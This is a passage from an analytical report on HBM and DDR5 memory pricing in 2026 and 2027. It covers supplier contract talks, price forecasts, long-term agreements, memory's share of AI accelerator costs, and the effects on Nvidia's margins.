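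But they could not have carried out the threat in full. HBM takes 23 percent of the three companies' DRAM wafers in 2026, according to TrendForce's figures in 장. If they used all of these wafers for ordinary DRAM, they would make about 30 percent more of it (23 ÷ 77), and the price would probably fall sharply. Their equipment for making vertical connections would also stand idle. A supplier could therefore earn the high DDR5 price by moving a few more wafers, but it would earn far less than that price implies if it abandoned HBM.

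Buyers had few alternatives. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reported that Nvidia considered using shorter stacks in its next accelerator. SK hynix saw such changes as evidence of how far demand exceeded supply, and said customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could deliver, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

On October 28, SK hynix announced that it had agreed its 2027 terms and that they would narrow the profit gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM. After its first-quarter results, Samsung had predicted the same narrowing, according to S&P Global (2026), but neither company said the gap would close. On October 29, Samsung told investors that it had sold all its 2027 HBM at its target prices, according to Edaily's *2027년 HBM 공급물량, 목표가격 협상 완료돼 솔드아웃* (2026).

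### Forecasts of 2027 prices

Forecasts rose as the talks went on. In July, *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who thought prices could more than double. In August, UBS forecast a smaller rise of 79 percent in the average price, while other analysts expected more than 50 percent. On September 29, TrendForce raised its forecast to 121 percent. 박 reported TrendForce's reasons: the shortage would last longer than it had thought, new generations would take time to reach good yields, and suppliers were bargaining harder. TrendForce's November update slightly lowered the forecast prices for both years but left the rise almost unchanged, at 122 percent, according to Sean.

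TrendForce's November forecast is a rise from $13.40 to $29.60 per gigabyte. Applying UBS's forecast of a 79 percent rise to the same starting price gives $23.90. UBS may have used a different starting price, and it published its forecast two months before the main negotiations ended.

TrendForce's forecasts by generation show how much of the increase comes from scarcity. In November, it put HBM4 at at least $2.05 per gigabit in 2026 and $3 to $5.50 in 2027. A 36 GB stack would therefore go from about $590 to between $860 and $1,580. It expected HBM4's share of HBM shipments to grow from 31 to 51 percent. If HBM4 costs $2.05 in 2026 and the average is $1.67, the other 69 percent of shipments, mostly HBM3E, must average $1.50. If those prices stayed the same, HBM4's larger share would raise the average by only 7 percent. Nearly all of the 122 percent increase therefore has to come from higher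 prices for each product and from the arrival of HBM4E, for which suppliers are discussing $5 or more.

Higher manufacturing costs can explain part of HBM4's price but hardly the increase in HBM3E's. In September, TrendForce expected HBM3E to cost $2.30 to $2.50 per gigabit in 2027, as 권 reported, up 53 to 67 percent from $1.50. HBM3E's design is unchanged and its yields have improved. SK hynix said in October that its HBM3E yields had exceeded their target for a mature product.

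The HBM4 price range is wide partly because suppliers charge different prices. An analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities told a seminar in October that Samsung's HBM4 contracts for 2027 ran from about $4 to the high $4s per gigabit, while the market had expected an average of $3.50. Some of SK hynix's HBM4 was reported to be in the low $3s, so Samsung, which undercut SK hynix on HBM3E, may now be charging more than SK hynix for at least part of its output.

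### Long-term agreements

Suppliers have also been signing long-term agreements (LTAs), multi-year contracts that cover ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. Samsung had signed LTAs with five large data center operators by July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By late October it had ten, was negotiating ten more, and aimed to commit 60 to 70 percent of its 2030 capacity to LTAs, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

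SK hynix had 14 long-term agreements covering more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. It described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, although that included volumes still under discussion. Prices in the agreements follow the market within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits to show that they will buy. Sean reported that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October, mainly because of multi-year memory purchases.

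These contracts make the premium harder to measure because DDR5 no longer has a single price. Some large cloud companies have a price cap, so TrendForce expected later increases to come mainly from customers without LTAs and from extra volumes sold outside those agreements. The average price across all customers better reflects what suppliers earn from DDR5, but the price of uncapped supply matters more when they choose between making a little more HBM and a little more DDR5.

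Both sides have reasons to commit because neither can be sure how long the shortage will last. TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to keep rising slowly through 2027 but considers 2028 very uncertain. Samsung is planning two new production phases of 200,000 wafers a month each, SK hynix wants 300,000 a month at its Yongin site, and China's CXMT also plans to expand. According to *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (권, 2026), Samsung expects the shortage to continue in 2028 because new factories take too long to build, and because HBM4E and the later HBM5 will have larger dies and so raise the trade ratio. Morningstar expects the market to turn in 2029.

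### The premium at the end of 2026

HBM's average price in 2026 is $13.40 per gigabyte, while the calculated minimum price of server DDR5 in the fourth quarter is $15.90 to $20.10. At these prices, HBM costs 0.66 to 0.84 times as much as DDR5. If DDR5 also rose by 30 percent in the second quarter, the ratio is only 0.51 to 0.65. HBM4 alone, at $2.05 per gigabit ($16.40 per gigabyte), costs 0.81 to 1.03 times the minimum DDR5 price.

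At a trade ratio of three, HBM at TrendForce's September forecast of $3.84 per gigabit for 2027 would earn as much per wafer as DDR5 at $1.28 per gigabit, or $10.24 per gigabyte. A 64 GB RDIMM would cost $655 at that DDR5 price, and CFM's contract price was already well above that in February. DDR5 would have to fall by 36 to 49 percent from its calculated level at the end of 2026 for HBM to earn as much per wafer again.

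TrendForce expects the opposite. It forecasts that conventional DRAM prices will rise 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 percent in the second, and 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two. If the minimum prices rise at these rates, DDR5 would average $2.14 to $3.05 per gigabit for the year. At $3.70, TrendForce's November forecast, HBM would cost 1.2 to 1.7 times as much per gigabit as DDR5, and a wafer of HBM would earn 40 to 58 percent as much as a wafer of DDR5.

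This estimate is consistent with TechInsights' forecast that the premium will widen again through the rest of the decade, and with SK hynix's statement that the profit gap will narrow. HBM is much further from matching DDR5's revenue per wafer, which at those DDR5 prices would require an average HBM price of $6.40 to $9.20 per gigabit in 2027.

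## HBM's share of the cost of an AI accelerator, 2024 to 2027

Memory was the largest cost in an AI accelerator even before the 2027 price increases. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI and cover chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and made in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI divides their component cost into four parts: HBM, the logic dies that do the computing, the advanced packaging that joins the two, and auxiliary parts such as circuit boards and power delivery. The estimates exclude servers, networking and cooling, as well as the chip designers' research costs and profits.

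Epoch AI calculates memory cost for each type of chip as follows:

HBM cost = number of chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield is the share of packages that work. When a package fails, the HBM inside it is wasted, so at a yield of 80 percent each working chip uses 1.25 chips' worth of memory. Few of these inputs are public, so Epoch AI assigns each a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value from each range and recalculates the cost. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

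| Component | Share of cost, 1Q24 | Share of cost, 4Q25 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Logic dies | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Auxiliary parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

Epoch AI estimated each range in the table by varying only that component's cost. If memory's cost is at one end of its range and all other costs are at the opposite end of theirs, memory's share could be anywhere from 42 to 62 percent in the first quarter of 2024 and from 54 to 73 percent in the last quarter of 2025.

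Total component spending rose from $22.0 billion in 2024 to $52.1 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for $19.4 billion of the $30.1 billion increase.

These results depend on Epoch AI's price for HBM3E, about $15 per gigabyte, the top of the $10 to $15 range that the evidence supports. At $10, memory's share in late 2025 would be 53 percent, just below even the wider range. The share would then have barely risen since early 2024, unless Epoch AI's prices for that period were also too high.

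### Why the B200's share is lower

Epoch AI estimates a much smaller share for memory in a single chip, Nvidia's B200. The chip's 192 GB of HBM3E costs $2,880 at Epoch AI's central price of $15 per gigabyte, or 45 percent of a total of roughly $6,400. At $10 per gigabyte, memory would cost $1,920 out of $5,440, or 35 percent, before any adjustment to packaging losses.

The B200 estimate differs from the industry figure partly because it lists packaging losses separately, while the industry totals count HBM lost in failed packages as memory. Epoch AI puts the B200's packaging yield between 65 and 95 percent. At an 80 percent yield, $720 of HBM is wasted for every working chip. Counting that waste as memory raises HBM's cost to $3,600 per chip and its share to 56 percent. If HBM cost $10 per gigabyte, the share including losses would be 46 percent. Epoch AI assumes that yields improved during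 2025, so losses probably added less by the end of the year.

The B200 also has an unusually large amount of logic for its memory. The older H200 has 141 GB of HBM and one large logic die instead of two, and Epoch AI estimates its cost at $3,480. At $15 per gigabyte, memory is 61 percent of that. The B300, which made up 63 percent of unit sales by the fourth quarter of 2025, has 288 GB. If its other parts cost the same as the B200's, memory would be 55 percent of the total before losses. Epoch AI assumes the B300 costs 25 to 40 percent more to package than the B200, which would make the share slightly lower.

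The industry totals include HBM that Nvidia had bought but not yet used. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI's central assumptions imply that about $1.0 billion of this was HBM bought in the fourth quarter. Excluding that HBM, memory's share that quarter would be about 61 percent instead of 63.

### More memory or more expensive memory

Most of the increase in memory cost per chip up to 2025 came from larger capacities. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of HBM, and the B300 has 288 GB. At the $13.50 per gigabyte calculated for 2023, the H100's memory would cost $1,080. The B300's would cost $4,320 at $15 per gigabyte. Of the $3,240 difference, $2,810 comes from the extra 208 GB at the old price and $430 from the higher price. If HBM3E actually cost $10 per gigabyte, the price fell, which offset part of the increase from added capacity.

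HBM's share rose much less than its cost per chip because the other components became more expensive too. Between 2024 and 2025, spending on HBM grew by a factor of 2.6, while spending on everything else doubled. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes HBM's larger share to the growing memory capacity of leading chips, including the B300 and Google's TPU v7.

### What 2027 prices would do

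A GPU with 288 GB of HBM4 has eight 36 GB stacks, which cost $4,400 in total at the $550 per stack reported for 2026. At TrendForce's forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for 2027, the same memory would cost $6,900 to $12,700. The increase of $2,500 to $8,300 could exceed the entire estimated cost of a B200.

The effect on memory's share follows from a simple formula. Suppose memory makes up a share s of a chip's cost and its price is multiplied by k. If nothing else changes, memory now costs sk and the other parts still cost 1 − s, so the new share is:

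s' = sk ÷ (1 − s + sk)

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that HBM contract prices could rise 70 to 140 percent in 2027, which gives k = 1.7 to 2.4. TrendForce later forecast an average price of $29.60 per gigabyte, about double Epoch AI's $15, which gives k = 2.0. The table applies all three values of k to Epoch AI's estimates as an illustration, not a forecast.

| Starting share | k = 1.7 | k = 2.0 | k = 2.4 |
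|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (B200, losses separate) | 58% | 62% | 66% |
| 56% (B200, losses included) | 68% | 72% | 75% |
| 63% (all chips, 4Q25) | 74% | 77% | 80% |

Uncertainty about the 2025 price of HBM3E has little effect on memory's final share. If the price was $10 per gigabyte, the starting share was 53 percent instead of 63, but the price would then have to almost triple to reach $29.60, and the final share would still be 77 percent. The cost of the other components matters more. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and estimates that wafers for this process cost more than those used for the B200. More expensive logic would reduce memory's share, as would putting less memory in each chip.

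### Nvidia's margins and prices

Rising costs have begun to affect Nvidia's profitability. In its fiscal third quarter, which ended on October 25, 2026, its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold) was 74.9 percent, excluding certain accounting items. Nvidia had forecast 74.0 percent in August (Nvidia, 2026). For the fourth quarter it forecast 71 to 72 percent, according to its results statement in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). At the midpoint of that forecast, the cost of goods sold would rise about 14 percent, from $25.10 to $28.50 per $100 of sales.

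The 2027 HBM contracts can explain little of this drop. Epoch AI assumes that HBM goes into a chip about eight weeks before the chip is sold, so most chips sold between late October and the end of January contain memory delivered in 2026. The more likely causes are the change from HBM3E to HBM4 and the price of the other DRAM in Nvidia's servers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the contract price of LPDDR5, the low-power memory that Nvidia's server processors use, more than tripled between early 2025 and April 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year*, 2026).

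According to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화*, Nvidia has to absorb the higher costs for now because it cannot raise prices on orders it has already accepted. It plans to charge more for new orders and expects a gross margin of 72 to 73 percent in fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027). Moriarty (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*, reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had already lowered expectations to that level in August.

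The size of the price increase is known only from the press. TrendForce relayed a Bloomberg report that Nvidia would charge over 15 percent more for its Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin servers from early 2027. If Nvidia raised all its prices by 15 percent and earned a margin of 72.5 percent, a product that sold for $100 and cost $25.10 in the third quarter would sell for $115 and cost $31.60. Its cost would rise by 26 percent, but Nvidia's gross profit on it would also rise, from $74.90 to $83.40. A lower margin therefore does not mean that Nvidia is paying for the memory out of its own profits, since in this example its customers would pay more than the full increase in cost.

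Fubon Research had estimated that Nvidia could keep its margin at 75 to 80 percent by raising system prices, even if the HBM4 in Rubin systems cost nearly twice as much as HBM3E. Nvidia's own target is lower, so either its costs are rising faster than Fubon assumed or it is choosing not to raise prices in proportion to them.

Nvidia has also committed to buying much more memory in advance. In the quarter that ended in July, it agreed to buy up to $160 billion of memory, partly through a supply pact with SK hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Its total supply commitments had reached $390 billion by late October, but 박 cautions that these also cover other parts and manufacturing capacity.

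Nvidia may also get a better price because of its large orders. SemiAnalysis claims that memory makers charge Nvidia well below what cloud companies and the rest of the market pay for DRAM. It considers AMD more exposed to rising prices, because AMD's accelerators generally carry more memory and AMD buys less memory overall. That claim covers DRAM in general, but Cantor also estimates a lower price for Nvidia on HBM4, at $32 per gigabyte compared with $40 for AMD, a difference of about $2,300 on a GPU with 288 GB. If Nvidia does pay less, estimates based on its prices understate memory's share of the cost of other companies' chips.

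### Chips with less memory

The other way to limit the cost is to use less HBM. Nvidia had planned to use 12-high HBM4E in Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin. Since the third quarter of 2026 it has also been evaluating 8-high HBM4E and both 12-high and 8-high HBM4, TrendForce reported in August. TrendForce attributed the review to the DRAM shortage, which limits how many wafers suppliers can devote to HBM, and to the risk that 12-high HBM4E might not pass validation or reach good yields on time. Several cloud companies were also considering less HBM for their own chips.

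Using fewer DRAM layers in a stack reduces its capacity but not necessarily its speed. TrendForce expects HBM4E to run each data connection at 14 to 16 gigabits per second, compared with 11 to 12 for an improved HBM4. Nvidia's priority for Rubin Ultra is speed, so TrendForce expects any cut to be in the number of layers. An 8-high HBM4E stack would keep the faster connections but hold a third less data than a 12-high stack.

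Replacing eight 12-high stacks with eight 8-high stacks cuts a GPU's memory by a third, from 288 GB to 192 GB. The cost of the memory falls by less, because 8-high memory costs 10 to 20 percent more per gigabyte, according to a TrendForce forecast reported by 박. If 12-high memory costs $29.60 per gigabyte, the total falls from $8,500 to between $6,300 and $6,800, a saving of 20 to 27 percent. On a chip where memory is 77 percent of the cost, that saving would lower memory's share only to 71 to 73 percent.

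Supply is probably the stronger reason to switch. Two 12-high stacks contain enough DRAM dies for three 8-high stacks, so the same dies could equip 50 percent more GPUs. TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow 50 to 60 percent in 2027. If every stack also went from twelve dies to eight of the same capacity, the number of stacks could grow 125 to 140 percent. A full switch is unlikely, and packaging or logic could run short first, but even a partial switch would let Nvidia sell many more chips. Each GPU would hold a smaller model or fewer conversations at once, so some customers would need more GPUs for the same work.

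### Memory's share of data center spending

TrendForce also forecasts that memory will take 68 percent of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47 percent in 2026. This measure is broader than HBM's share of an accelerator's cost. The memory spending also includes ordinary DRAM and NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, and the capital spending includes buildings and power equipment. TrendForce expects contract prices in 2026 to rise by about 270 percent for server DRAM and 235 percent for the solid-state drives used in data centers.

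HBM can make up most of an accelerator's component cost but only a small part of the price a cloud company pays for it. In the third quarter, Nvidia's costs were 25 percent of its sales. Even if those costs were all for accelerator components and HBM made up 63 percent of them, HBM would account for only 16 percent of the price. If HBM's share of the costs were 77 percent and Nvidia's gross margin were 72.5 percent, HBM would account for 21 percent of the price. For memory to take 68 percent of all capital spending, cloud companies would therefore have to spend much of their budgets on server DRAM and solid-state drives.

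SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2026 is much lower, at about 30 percent, up from 8 percent in 2023 and 2024. SemiAnalysis made the estimate in April, when it expected DRAM prices to more than double that year. In August, TrendForce forecast a larger rise for server DRAM, which may explain some of the gap.

TrendForce's 2027 figure of 68 percent is probably too high. TrendForce expects total capital spending to grow by 50 percent that year. If memory's share rises from 47 to 68 percent at the same time, spending on memory more than doubles and spending on everything else falls by 9 percent. That fall is hard to reconcile with Nvidia selling more accelerators at higher prices.
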